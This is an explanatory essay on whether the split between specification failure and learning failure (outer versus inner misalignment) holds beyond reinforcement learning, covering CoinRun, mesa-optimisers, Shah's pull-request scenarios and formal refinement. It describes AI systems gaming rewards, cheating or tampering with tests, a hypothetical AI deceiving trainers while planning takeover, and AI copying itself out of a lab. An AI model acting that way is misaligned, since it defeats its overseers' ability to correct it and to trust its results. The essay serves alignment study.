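# Wrong objective or wrong learned solution: does the distinction hold outside reinforcement learning?

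## What are specification failure and learning failure?

AI alignment is the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their designers want. When a system misbehaves, researchers often ask whether the cause was a specification failure or a learning failure. In a *specification failure*, the designers wrote down the wrong objective, and the system performed well on it. In a *learning failure*, the designers wrote down a sound objective, but the system learned something else that happened to fit its training. Researchers developed this distinction mainly for reinforcement learning, a method in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behavior to collect more reward. Much of AI is built with other methods, such as program synthesis, evolutionary search and text prediction, and it is much less obvious that the distinction applies to them.

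The *intended behaviour* is what the designers want, whether or not anyone has written it down. The *written objective* is the formula, program or set of tests that stands in for it while the system is being built. In reinforcement learning, this is a reward function, usually a piece of code that takes in what just happened and returns a number. In supervised learning, where a system learns from examples labelled with the right answers, it is a *loss*, a number that measures how far the system's answers are from the right ones and that training is meant to reduce. The *learned solution* is what training produces. In reinforcement learning, it is a *policy*, a rule (today usually a neural network) that turns observations into actions.

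In rough outline, a policy in training acts in an environment, a reward function scores the results, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy's network so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. After many rounds, the policy should collect close to the largest possible expected sum of rewards. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a search through the space of possible policies. This description is useful because it separates the reward function that guides the search from the policy that the search finds. Once trained, the policy acts without the reward function, using whatever training left in its network.

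A system's *training distribution* is the set of situations it encounters in training and how often each occurs. A *distribution shift* is a difference between those situations and the ones it encounters later. Several policies can score equally well in training but behave quite differently after a shift. Which one the system learns depends partly on chance and partly on its *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes it more likely to learn one solution than others that fit the training data equally well.

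### Two ways of drawing the line

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective represented inside it. A learning algorithm is an optimiser in this sense, since it searches through possible network parameters, and the criterion it uses is the *base objective*. The network it finds might also be an optimiser, for instance one that predicts the outcomes of various plans and picks the plan with the best result. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta") and its criterion the *mesa-objective*.

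The mesa-objective is whatever objective the search found that worked well in the training environment, not one that a programmer wrote. *Outer alignment* means closing the gap between the programmers' goal and the base objective, and *inner alignment* means closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective.

A toy example from the same paper shows how the inner gap can arise unnoticed. An agent learns to navigate mazes, with a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. In training, every door is red, and "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. If the agent is then put in mazes with blue doors and a few red objects that are not doors, it might go to the doors or, just as skilfully, to the red objects, because its training rewards are compatible with either.

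This formulation requires a mesa-objective, and often there is none. Hubinger and colleagues note that image classifiers, for example, generally do no internal optimising. An observer cannot tell from behaviour alone whether a system is an optimiser, because that depends on its internal workings. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle without searching for ways to do so. Hubinger and colleagues use a separate term, *behavioural objective*, for the goal a system appears to pursue. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, but only the useless one of behaving like a bottle cap.

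In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) instead base their account on behaviour and don't require the system to perform internal search. Following Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and DeepMind's safety team (2018), they distinguish three objectives. The *ideal objective* describes the behaviour the designers want, the *design objective* is the one they actually use to build the system, and the *revealed objective* is the one that best describes what the system does. A mismatch between the ideal and design objectives is a specification failure, and a mismatch between the design and revealed objectives is a learning failure.

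| Plain term | Hubinger and colleagues | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Intended behaviour | the programmers' intended goal | ideal objective |
| Written objective | base objective | design objective |
| What the learned solution pursues | mesa-objective, if it has one | revealed objective |
| Specification failure | failure of outer alignment | specification gaming, outer misalignment |
| Learning failure | failure of inner alignment | goal misgeneralization, inner misalignment |

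The behavioural version covers far more systems, but its drawback is that a system can have one revealed objective in training and another in use. This is because, on this account, a goal is something an observer attributes to a system in a particular setting. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that there is no unique revealed objective.

They also reserve the term *goal misgeneralization* for systems that stay competent. One of their agents learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the experimenters flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. It had failed to generalise, but it was hardly pursuing a wrong goal. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that bot around the obstacles. It accumulated penalties and scored worse than if it had done nothing, even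 though it could observe its own past rewards.

### The boat and the coin

The standard example of a specification failure comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that was among the video games OpenAI was using to train agents in 2016. Most people would say that the point of the game is to finish quickly and ahead of the other players. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the course, not directly for progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the researchers assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, and used it as the reward.

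The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap so that the targets had just reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but scored on average 20 percent more than human players. DeepMind (2020) analyses the case as one of reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for intermediate steps to make learning easier. Such rewards can change which policy is best, and here they made going in circles the best policy. A stronger learner would therefore not have helped, because the agent had already learned its written objective well. The problem appeared in training, without any distribution shift.

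Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) give the standard example of a learning failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a neural network to play CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gave a reward of 10, and nothing else gave any reward. The network saw only the pixels on the screen and trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 automatically generated levels. The levels varied a great deal, but in every one the coin sat at the far right, next to a wall, and touching it ended the episode.

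For the test, the researchers moved the coin to a random place the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally went straight past the coin to the end of the level and so missed the reward.

An agent that isn't seeking the coin will still bump into it sometimes, so Langosco and colleagues also measured how often that happens when the coin is invisible. Their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than this baseline, which suggests that the coin had some influence on its behavior. That influence cannot have been large, because when Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, their agent earned almost the same reward whether the coin was visible or not.

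The agent could instead have learned "go right" or "go to the wall", since both fit the training levels. To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through to the other side, which suggests it had learned "go right". But the "critic", the part of the system that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. The agent's behaviour and the critic's estimates therefore reflected different wrong objectives, neither involving the coin, even though both came from the same training run and reward.

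More varied training largely fixed the problem. Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels made the agent far more likely to go for it. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. Neither change altered the reward function, which is the best evidence that it was not at fault.

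### Why these cases look clean

Ngo (2022), in *Outer vs inner misalignment*, gives a procedure for sorting such cases. The first step is to train a policy until it earns high reward, then put it in a new environment without further training. There it may behave incompetently, competently and as desired, or competently but undesirably. In the third case, the next step is to score its behaviour with the original reward function. A high score means that the reward was wrong, and a low score means that the policy learned the wrong thing. Langosco and colleagues make the same distinction. The boat scores high, so it is a specification failure, while the agent that runs past the coin scores low, so it is a learning failure.

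The procedure works here because the reward is a program that anyone can run on situations that never came up in training. CoinRun gives a reward of 10 for touching the coin, wherever the coin is. We can therefore score a level with the coin in the middle without asking what the designers would have wanted, looking inside the network, or guessing at its goals. The written objective is independent of both the training levels and the policy, so it applies as clearly to new levels as to old ones. It also helps that hardly anyone disputes what the agents were meant to do, which is to finish the race in the boat game and get the coin in CoinRun.

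A variant from the same set of experiments is harder to classify. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested it in mazes that held a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89 percent of the time. They say this was a learning failure if the agent was meant to collect lines and not gems. A reward for reaching yellow lines does not settle the question, because the test mazes contain no yellow line. Ngo makes the general point that after a large enough shift from the training environment, there may be many reasonable ways to extend the original reward, and the distinction between specification failure and learning failure becomes unclear even within reinforcement learning.

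### From games to other kinds of learning

Researchers still use the distinction. Bengio and colleagues name "goal misspecification" and "goal misgeneralization" as the two general ways in which reward maximisation could produce misaligned agents, describe the coin experiment, and add that one system can have both problems at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies the same pair to general-purpose AI. It also uses the coin example, and it illustrates a wrong objective with an experiment in which human feedback made systems better at convincing people that their answers were right, without improving the answers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives specification gaming and goal misgeneralization as the two possible sources of misalignment. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agents built on language models, also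 treats them as a pair.

Researchers use the distinction widely but don't all draw it in the same place. When an objective leaves several readings open, Bengio and colleagues tend to count that as misspecification, while Shah and colleagues treat it as the typical cause of misgeneralization. The recurring coin example also comes from reinforcement learning, and its reward is one that anyone can run on a new level.

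Shah and colleagues give a broader definition that covers any learning system. It starts with a family of functions from inputs to outputs, and a scoring function that rates each of them on the training data. Misgeneralization is possible when two functions both score well on the training data but differ on the test data. It counts as goal misgeneralization if the system could do the intended task in the new setting, with at most some quick tuning, but instead behaves in a way that fits some other goal. The definition doesn't require rewards, policies or neural networks. One of their examples is a language model that picks up a task from its prompt.

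Their simplest case involves no neural network. An assistant books flights for a user named Alice by finding weights for cost, number of stops and night travel that explain her past choices. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three, stops most of all. In both training examples she picks the only non-stop flight. In one of them, she chooses a non-stop night flight costing 7 over a one-stop night flight costing 4. This choice shows only that three times her weight on cost is at least her weight on stops. Her true weights satisfy this condition (−3 is more than −5), but so do the weights 1, −5 and 2, which describe someone who enjoys expensive night flights and also explain all her other choices. An assistant that happens to learn these weights will later book the worst flight on the list.

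The case fits the definition, but unlike in CoinRun, the written objective can't be applied to new cases by itself. The scoring function here is accuracy, the share of cases in which the assistant picks what Alice would pick. To score the assistant on a new list of flights, someone has to find out which flight Alice would pick. The objective therefore depends on the intended behaviour it was supposed to stand in for, which makes it hard to say how the objective could be checked separately.

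Langosco and colleagues stayed with reinforcement learning because, they argue, a system's capabilities and goals can be formally separated there, which is difficult in supervised learning. In reinforcement learning, they say, capabilities correspond roughly to the system's understanding of how the environment works, and goals to the reward function. Ngo thought the same concepts could apply to supervised and self-supervised learning, with "model" in place of "policy" and "loss function" in place of "reward function". He called the extent to which the inner alignment problem would arise there "an important open question".

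## Is the line clear even in reinforcement learning?

The boat and the coin are easy to classify because their rewards are written in code. In many other reinforcement learning systems, the rewards come from people, who can only judge the cases they see. Rohin Shah, first author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, used two scenarios to show how confusing the classification then becomes.

In both scenarios, developers train an AI system to write pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. Programmers tell the system what they need, check whether its pull request is useful, and merge it if it is. The system earns a reward for each merge, and during training the programmers always judge correctly. After deployment, it builds farms where it forces people to spend all day merging pull requests that add nothing but useless print statements. The plain scenario ends there. In the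 deceptive scenario, the system also realized during training that it was being trained, and was already planning to take over the world and build the farms. It wrote useful pull requests to trick the programmers into thinking it was helpful.

Shah asked more than ten full-time alignment researchers about both versions. Most called the plain version outer misalignment, and almost all called the deceptive version inner misalignment. These answers are inconsistent, because the deceptive version only adds information to the plain one. Anyone who is sure the deceptive version is inner misalignment should call the plain version either inner misalignment or ambiguous.

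This was a small, informal poll, and the researchers changed their minds fairly quickly once they discussed it, so it is mainly evidence about first intuitions. Shah suspects that people think "outer" when the description focuses on the training process and "inner" when it focuses on what the model is thinking. But most failures involve both a training process that produces a bad model and a bad model that then does damage. Some people may also treat deliberate deception as the mark of inner misalignment. That would include the vast majority of catastrophic scenarios, since Shah expects the AI to deceive people in nearly all of them.

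A more charitable explanation is that the researchers thought hidden deception was unlikely unless the story mentioned it. Shah doubts this, though one reader replied that they had reasoned roughly this way.

### Three ways to classify a failure

The most familiar method is to compare the intended behaviour, the written objective and what the system actually does. But the written objective for the pull requests is unclear. It could be how well a pull request implements the requested feature, as judged by a programmer, in which case the print statements score very badly. It could also be the probability that a programmer will merge the pull request, in which case the farms score very well. The training data cannot show which measure was the objective, because the two agreed on every pull request in it.

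To choose between the two diagnoses, we have to decide what reward the programmers *would* have given in a situation that never came up. We could count the merges they make as captives, or ask what the same people would say if they were free. This is hardly a problem in CoinRun, because we can read the reward from the code.

One of Shah's readers pointed out that we can often find out what the reward would have been by running the reward function or asking the human raters. The reader objected instead that a reward nobody gave during training had no influence on the trained system, so it is strange to use it to judge what went wrong. Shah agreed that this was another reason for scepticism. The objection applies even when the reward is code, because the score that CoinRun's reward function gives on a new level played no part in producing the agent's behaviour there.

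The second method avoids this problem by looking only at the feedback the system received. A failure is outer if the feedback on the training data was bad, and inner if that feedback was good but the system still behaved badly later. (*“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* instead counts failures caused by a changed environment as outer.) Sorting by feedback also better matches what developers can do about a failure, because correcting feedback that is wrong only on inputs training never includes leaves the system unchanged.

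But it's unclear what makes feedback good. It might be enough to reward good outputs and withhold reward from bad ones. Or good feedback might have to reward good outputs only when the system chose them for the right reasons. By the stricter standard, the programmers in the deceptive version gave bad feedback every time they approved a useful pull request, because the system wrote it to trick them.

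| Method and choice | Plain version | Deceptive version |
|---|---|---|
| By objective, if the objective is usefulness as judged by a programmer | inner | inner |
| By objective, if the objective is the probability of a merge | outer | outer |
| By feedback, if good feedback rewards good outputs | inner | inner |
| By feedback, if good feedback also requires good reasons | ambiguous | outer |

No row gives the researchers' combination of outer for the plain version and inner for the deceptive one.

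The choice of standard matters in real experiments too. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) had a language model solve coding problems under a prompt that encouraged it to cheat, for example by writing special code for a particular test case. They threw out every solution that cheated and trained models on the 146 honest ones that remained, including the written reasoning, but with the encouraging prompt removed. GPT-4o cheated more after this training, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which cheated a lot to begin with, cheated less. Every model cheated more than it did after training that kept the prompt in.

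Every output in the training data was good, so by the looser standard the fault must lie in what the models learned. But Azarbal notes that the effect can appear even when the training and test problems come from the same distribution, so a change of environment can't explain it. By the stricter standard the feedback was bad, because training reinforced reasoning about the tests along with the honest answers. About half of the reasoning texts mentioned a test case, and 32 percent stated an intention to pass the tests. Readers suggested repeating the experiment with the answers alone, which would show how much of the effect comes from the written reasoning. The experiment used supervised training on selected outputs rather than a running reward, but the problem of defining good feedback is the same.

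Even with a fixed standard, someone has to decide how much bad feedback makes a failure outer. *Countdown-Code* (2026) studies language models that can either solve an arithmetic puzzle or tamper with the program that tests their answers. The researchers found that models could learn to tamper when as little as 1 percent of their training examples contained tampering. It is unclear whether to attribute this failure to those examples or to the way the models learned from so few of them.

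The third method, which seems suited to mixed cases, classifies a failure by its root cause, meaning whether it came mainly from incorrect rewards or mainly from the learner's inductive bias. Shah objects that there is often no single root cause, so someone still has to decide which contribution was the main one.

### How far would the rewards have to change?

The root-cause method comes from Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment*. To make it more precise, Ngo proposes asking how much we would have had to change the training rewards to prevent the misbehaviour. Asking whether the rewards or the policy's inductive biases were involved doesn't help, because every action depends on both. Techniques that trace a model's outputs to particular training examples might let us measure how large a change was needed. The failure is clearly outer if correcting a few examples would have been enough, and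 clearly inner if the bias towards misbehaviour is so strong that hardly any change to the rewards would have prevented it.

By this test, the tampering in *Countdown-Code* looks like an outer failure, because removing a few bad examples would remove its source. The pull-request scenarios have no mistaken merges to correct, which points to an inner failure. But the classification depends partly on which rewards the developers can give. Ngo mentions speculative proposals to base rewards on a network's internal activations as well as its actions. If these work, the developers could have penalised the deceptive system for its plans, and the same failure would count as outer. Ngo thinks this is a good thing, because outer failures are easier to see and so easier to fix.

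Ngo also gives a version based on the policy's goals. A *goal* is an internal representation of some feature of outcomes that closely tracks how valuable the policy estimates those outcomes to be. A *final goal* keeps this connection even after allowing for other features, while an instrumental goal matters mainly as a means to something else. A policy is misaligned if its final goals correlate poorly with human preferences, and the misalignment is outer to the extent that different training rewards could have prevented it. A policy with no goals is neither aligned nor misaligned. DeepMind found some evidence that networks represent outcomes in this way: an agent trained on the video game Quake III had neurons that respond when its flag is taken. But the definition can't be applied without knowing whether a network estimates the value of different outcomes, and in 2022 Ngo did not know whether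 GPT-3 did this for the outcomes of a conversation.

The discussion so far assumes that training stops before deployment. Ngo expects very capable systems to keep learning while in use, so it also matters how easily feedback can change their goals. If a little corrective feedback would have changed a policy's goals before it did serious harm, the failure was mainly due to the rewards it received during deployment, and Ngo calls this an *online outer alignment failure*. If the goals barely respond to feedback, better rewards earlier in training might have prevented them from forming, or the inductive bias might have been too strong for any rewards to overcome.

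A policy's goals might take 10, 1,000 or 100,000 updates to change, and it is unclear where the policy stops being easy to correct. Ngo would rather treat ease of correction as a spectrum, but offers a possible cut-off based on Paul Christiano's distinction between low-stakes and high-stakes settings. In a low-stakes setting, a catastrophe takes many steps of misbehaviour, so there is time for feedback to work, while in a high-stakes setting the policy could set one in motion in a few steps, for instance by disabling human control over its training. Under this cut-off, a system that builds its farms gradually and responds to correction would be an outer failure, and one that seizes control overnight would not. Shah thinks the cut-off doesn't help with real failures, because the stakes are a property of the environment and the real world is always high-stakes.

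Ngo puts reward tampering in a category of its own. If the reward runs on hardware that is easy to hack, and the agent learns to hack it, neither "outer" nor "inner" seems to be the right label.

### Scoring everything a policy would do

Shah concludes that people should stop trying to sort arbitrary failures into outer and inner, although he accepts that the boat and the coin are clear cases. He thinks the distinction is more useful for structuring a plan to build an aligned system. davidad (2022), in *Reframing inner alignment*, sets out a plan of this kind. It has two parts:

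- *Reward specification* means finding a function J that gives each policy π a score J(π), such that any policy with a nearly optimal score is desirable.
- *Adequate policy learning* means finding a policy whose score really is nearly optimal.

Suppose that every policy scoring within some margin ε of the best possible score is safe enough, and that training produces such a policy with probability greater than p. Then training produces a safe enough policy with probability greater than p, and this conclusion requires no assumption about the policy's goals.

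Unlike the reward signal in ordinary training, J depends on everything the policy would do, including in rare situations that training never samples. Training only estimates J from a finite sample, so a policy that does well on the sample can have a poor score overall, and a capable enough policy may skilfully exploit the difference. davidad thinks the idea of a mesa-optimiser belongs in the explanation of why adequate policy learning is so hard. Checking that a network has the right internal goal is not necessary for safety, since a faithful computer copy of a decent person would contain all sorts of goals and still be safe. Nor is it sufficient, since a well-meaning but clumsy system might accidentally use up the atmosphere's oxygen.

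Deception then needs no special treatment. If a deceptive policy is dangerous, it must do something bad on some trajectory (a possible course of events), and J can give it a lower score for that. In the pull-request case, J would penalise the farms whatever the system was thinking when it wrote its useful code. davidad is wary of relying on detectors of deception inside a network. Two networks can behave identically in every situation while working differently inside, so a search for networks that pass the detector may find a version whose deception the detector misses.

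Erik Jenner objected that this moves all the problems people usually call inner alignment into reward specification. davidad confirmed that J covers all trajectories, but said it only has to detect bad behaviour. Computing J, or proving bounds on it, would be extremely hard, but he counts that as part of adequate policy learning. He said the less obvious difficulty in reward specification is defining the environment realistically.

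Jenner thought that this reintroduced the problem of deception. If the model of the world inside J is good enough for most purposes but differs from reality in ways an AI can detect, a policy could behave well throughout the modelled world and still destroy the real one. Jenner considered it hopeless to specify the environment well enough to rule this out. He also thought an imperfect deception detector could be useful if it made training less likely to settle on the simplest deceptive policies.

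davidad accepted that an inaccurate world model would be a weakness, but argued that matching a model to reality is a more natural task than matching an AI to human values. He also suggested that the danger is limited by how far the model is from reality, so that a total variation distance of 1 percent could add only about a 1 percent chance of failure. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the modelled and real outcomes of a policy are that close, its chance of causing a catastrophe can't differ between them by more than one percentage point. davidad was not sure of the exact theorem, and the bound helps only if it holds for the policy that developers actually deploy, which may steer towards just those situations that the model gets wrong.

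Alex Turner raised a different problem. He thought it extremely probable that some policies could do bad things and still get a good score on J. davidad agreed that this was true of most choices of J, and considered it an outer alignment problem.

The reformulation is much clearer about what each part has to achieve, but we can use it to classify the pull requests case only once someone has defined J. If J is the considered judgement of free programmers, the developers chose a good score and failed to optimise it, but if J is whatever leads people to click "merge", they chose a bad score. davidad's own plan requires a formally defined J with an explicit model of the world, which is much more than a stream of human approvals.

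### Does a reward have to state the goal?

Turner (2022), in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, argues that designers don't need an objective that captures what they want, or a system that pursues that objective. He treats a loss or reward as a tool for changing a network, like a sculptor's chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. For example, a trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs might begin by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws. The trainer doesn't want the dog to lift its paws for its own sake, but rewarding this helps the dog learn to stand.

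The mechanics of training support at least part of this view. A reward affects a network only through the updates it causes. Ordinarily, the network never sees the reward function, and programmers could delete and restore the function between updates without changing the result. Turner also points to humans. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade is acting on values that past rewards helped form, not seeking whatever activates his brain's reward system. By the usual definition, such values are failures of inner alignment, and Turner argues that human values have never formed any other way. This evidence is weaker because, as Turner grants, people and AI systems have different inductive biases.

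One of Turner's examples fits the usual distinction especially poorly. A trainer watches through one-way glass as an AI solves mazes, and presses a reward button whenever the AI appears to reach the gold coin at the end. The rewards fit "touch a metal disk" as well as they fit "get the gold coin", and an AI could also earn them by putting a fake video display in the window. Suppose the AI nevertheless comes to care only about gold coins. By the usual definitions there were two failures, because the written objective was flawed and the learned solution departs from it, but the trainer has the system he wanted.

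Hubinger, who helped coin the terms, has since said that "our biggest mistake" in formulating them was to presume that an aligned model would be built by finding an aligned loss function and training a model to optimise it. He still expects that in practice the trainer would need more rewards, to rule out silver coins and perhaps to discourage deception. Other readers accepted the comparison with a chisel but concluded that if a reward does not determine which goals a network learns, designers have even less control than they thought.

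Turner does accept the ordinary view for chess, where a program can recognise a win and it makes sense to reward winning. He later cited the experiment with honest coding solutions in support of his own view, because the training seems to have reinforced the reasoning behind the answers as well as the answers. Some readers replied that researchers had already worried about systems earning reward for the wrong reasons before he wrote about it.

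In *Reward Function Design*, Steven Byrnes (2025) defends the distinction, but only for reward functions he calls "behaviorist", which depend solely on an AI's outward actions and the state of the world. Outer misalignment occurs when such a function rewards the system for something its programmer didn't want, or takes reward away for something the programmer did want. Inner misalignment arises when the system does the right thing for the wrong reasons and is rewarded anyway. On these definitions, both pull-request scenarios are inner misalignment, because the programmers never rewarded a bad pull request in training.

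Byrnes is discussing actor-critic reinforcement learning, in which the agent judges its plans using a learned estimate of future reward. Training pulls this estimate towards the real reward, but the two can differ when the agent thinks of a new kind of plan. He compares this to people who refuse to try an addictive drug. Their brain's reward system would respond well to the drug, but they avoid it because their learned estimate of its reward is low. If an AI's estimate is wrong, the reward function will usually correct it after the AI has carried out the plan. That is too late if the plan was to copy itself out of the lab or rewrite its own reward function.

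This version of the distinction doesn't require anyone to imagine what captive programmers would have approved. It also survives part of Turner's criticism, because a reward function can match the programmer's wishes about behaviour even if the AI doesn't adopt that function as a goal. But Byrnes concedes that if rewards depend on an AI's thoughts, the distinction "stops being such a useful abstraction". A reward that can detect bad reasons is meant to deal with the same cases that his definition classifies as inner. Shah answers that the terms stay meaningful if we define good feedback as rewarding the right action done for the right reasons, but he doubts that they will help much in sorting real failures.

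The concession matters more because Byrnes expects behaviorist rewards to end badly. The system receives the same signal whether it is penalized for lying or for being caught lying, and he thinks a sufficiently capable AI will learn to avoid only being caught. The distinction is therefore clearest in the kind of training he thinks developers should move away from.

Even with behaviorist rewards, classifying a failure requires information that outsiders may not have. In 2025, people commonly described lying and cheating by OpenAI's o3 model as "reward hacking", a near-synonym for specification failure. Byrnes asked why in *steve2152's Shortform*. The term fits if training rewarded o3 for answers it got right by lying and cheating, but as Byrnes put it, "we don't know if that happened at all". One reader suggested another partial explanation for the lying. If training gave zero reward for both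 a wrong answer and "I don't know", o3 would have gained nothing by admitting it was stuck.

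## What do formal methods mean by meeting a specification?

The researchers who disagreed about the pull requests had no exact statement of the written objective. Formal methods is the branch of computer science that uses mathematics to specify programs and prove properties of them, and it starts with an exact statement. A program is correct only relative to a specification, which must be precise enough to use in a proof.

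### Preconditions, postconditions and refinement

A specification usually has two parts. The *precondition* is a condition on the values a program starts with, and the *postcondition* is a condition on the values it finishes with. Whenever the precondition holds at the start, the program has to stop, and the postcondition has to hold when it does. If the precondition is false at the start, the program may do anything, including run forever. (A looser standard, partial correctness, requires the right result only if the program stops, as Cavalcanti, Sampaio and Woodcock explain in *Refinement*.)

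Edsger Dijkstra introduced a way to calculate whether a program meets such a specification. The *weakest precondition* wp(P, Q) describes exactly those starting states from which program P is certain to stop with Q true. For a program that sets a variable to a new value, we find it by replacing the variable in Q with its new value. If the program subtracts 1 from a whole number x, and we want x ≥ 0 afterwards, then x − 1 ≥ 0 must hold beforehand, so the weakest precondition is x ≥ 1. A program meets its specification if the stated precondition implies the weakest one.

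Morgan, Robinson and Gardiner (1988), in *On the Refinement Calculus*, treat specifications as programs too, though mostly ones that no computer can run. A specification is certain to achieve Q if its precondition holds and every result its postcondition allows also satisfies Q. Specifications therefore have weakest preconditions of their own, and a single definition can compare a specification with a program, or two of either kind:

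P refines S if, for every postcondition Q, wp(S, Q) implies wp(P, Q).

P must accept at least the inputs that S accepts, and on those inputs it must not produce any outcome that S rules out. Morgan and colleagues give an example. One program halves a number if 2 divides it, or divides it by 3 if 3 divides it, and may do either when both are possible. From 6 it can produce 3 or 2, and for 7 it guarantees nothing. A second program halves even numbers and divides all others by 3, rounding down. It always turns 6 into 3, and it gives an answer for 7. The second program refines the first because it works on more inputs and fixes a choice that the first left open. Designers deliberately leave such choices open to settle later, although settling them can lose a few properties, such as secrecy.

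Refinement is also transitive. If M refines S and P refines M, then wp(S, Q) implies wp(M, Q), which implies wp(P, Q), so P refines S. *On the notion of correct refinement of programs* (Back, 1980) uses this to justify building programs in small steps. If the first version satisfies the specification and each later version refines the one before, the last version satisfies it too. If the last version turns out to be wrong, at least one step was not a refinement, so a developer can find the fault by checking the steps one at a time. In Dijkstra's language, refining one part of a program also refines the whole, so the developer can check each part separately.

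Training a neural network also produces a long series of programs, one for each update. But an update that lowers the average loss can still make some individual answers worse, so the updates are not in general refinements. When a trained system fails, there is therefore no single faulty step to look for, which is one reason the root cause is so hard to find.

### A square root, step by step

Morgan and colleagues derive a program that finds the square root of a whole number, rounded down. With x as the input and r as the answer, both whole numbers and neither negative, the specification is:

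- Precondition: x ≥ 0
- Postcondition: r² ≤ x and x < (r + 1)²

For x = 10, only r = 3 satisfies the postcondition, since 9 is at most 10 and 16 is more than 10.

The derivation begins by adding a second variable, u, as an upper limit. The program will keep r² ≤ x < u² true throughout and stop when u is r + 1, at which point the postcondition holds. The starting values are r = 0 and u = x + 1, which make the condition true. The derivation ends with a loop that narrows the gap between r and u. Each pass computes m, the number halfway between r and u, rounded down. If m² ≤ x, the program raises r to m, and otherwise it lowers u to m. For x = 10, u starts at 11 and drops to 5, r rises to 2 and then to 3, u drops to 4, and the program stops with r = 3.

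If a programmer writes m² < x in place of m² ≤ x, the program returns 2 for x = 9 instead of 3. The steps that added u and chose the starting values are still valid. The fault is in the step that decides between raising r and lowering u. When m is 3, the program lowers u to 3, which breaks the requirement that x < u², since 9 < 3² is false. Morgan and colleagues insist that developers keep the whole derivation, with the reason for each step, because they cannot make corrections reliably without it. A step that introduces an impossible specification does less damage. No runnable program refines such a specification, so the developer gets stuck but does not end up with a wrong program.

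The mistake can instead be in the specification. Suppose someone leaves out the second half of the postcondition, leaving only r² ≤ x. For x = 10, the answers 0, 1, 2 and 3 are then all acceptable. A program that always returns 0 meets this specification, because wp(r := 0, r² ≤ x) is 0 ≤ x, which is the precondition. For the full postcondition, the same program's weakest precondition is 0 ≤ x < 1, so the program is right only when x is 0.

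No check of this program against the weaker specification will find a fault, because the program satisfies it. If we think of a specification as the set of programs that satisfy it, leaving out half the condition has let useless programs into the set. The fault is like the one in the boat race, where the agent did well by an objective that left out finishing. The programmer's m² < x is closer to the coin case, because the specification is right and the program departs from it. In this setting, the distinction between specification failure and learning failure is clear.

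### From the program to the world

The square root is an easy case because the desired result is a number inside the computer. People usually want software to have some effect outside it. The software engineers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked out how a specification relates to such effects in a series of papers in the 1990s. Their formula is usually written

D, S ⊢ R

Jackson (1997) explains the three parts in *The meaning of requirements*, using the letter E where others use D. The *requirements* R describe what people want to be true in the world. The *domain assumptions* D describe what is true of the world regardless of what the software does. The *specification* S describes how the software should behave, and may refer only to events at the boundary between the software and the world, such as sensor readings and motor commands. The symbol ⊢ means that R can be deduced from D and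 S without further knowledge about the world.

One of Jackson's examples is a lift that must stop level with a floor. The software can only switch the motor on and off and read a sensor at each floor, so it cannot observe the car's position directly. The domain assumptions are that the sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and that the car rises another 8 inches after the motor goes off. If the specification is to switch off the motor when the sensor comes on, the car will stop a quarter of an inch below the floor.

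If D is true, the program refines S, and D and S together entail R, then R holds. So if the lift stops in the wrong place, at least one of these three conditions is false.

| What went wrong | Example with the lift | In the two-way split |
|---|---|---|
| S is not enough for R | The specification is to switch off the motor two seconds after the sensor comes on | Specification failure |
| The program does not refine S | The program misses the sensor signal if someone presses a button at the same moment | Learning failure, if training produced the program |
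| D is false | The car now rises 12 inches after the motor goes off, and stops almost 4 inches too high | No counterpart |

Easterbrook's *What are requirements?* (2004) describes an accident in which a false assumption played a part. An aircraft should be able to use reverse thrust, which slows it after landing, only when it is moving on the runway. The control software cannot detect this, but it can detect pulses from sensors on the wheels. A simplified specification therefore allows reverse thrust if and only if there are wheel pulses. Software that meets this specification behaves correctly if the pulses occur exactly when the wheels turn, and the wheels turn exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway. In 1993, a Lufthansa aircraft touched down very lightly on a wet runway in Warsaw, and the flight computer did not detect the landing. The pilot could not engage reverse thrust,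 the aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and two people died. There were several causes, but software that followed this specification perfectly would still have failed, because the assumption about the wheels was false.

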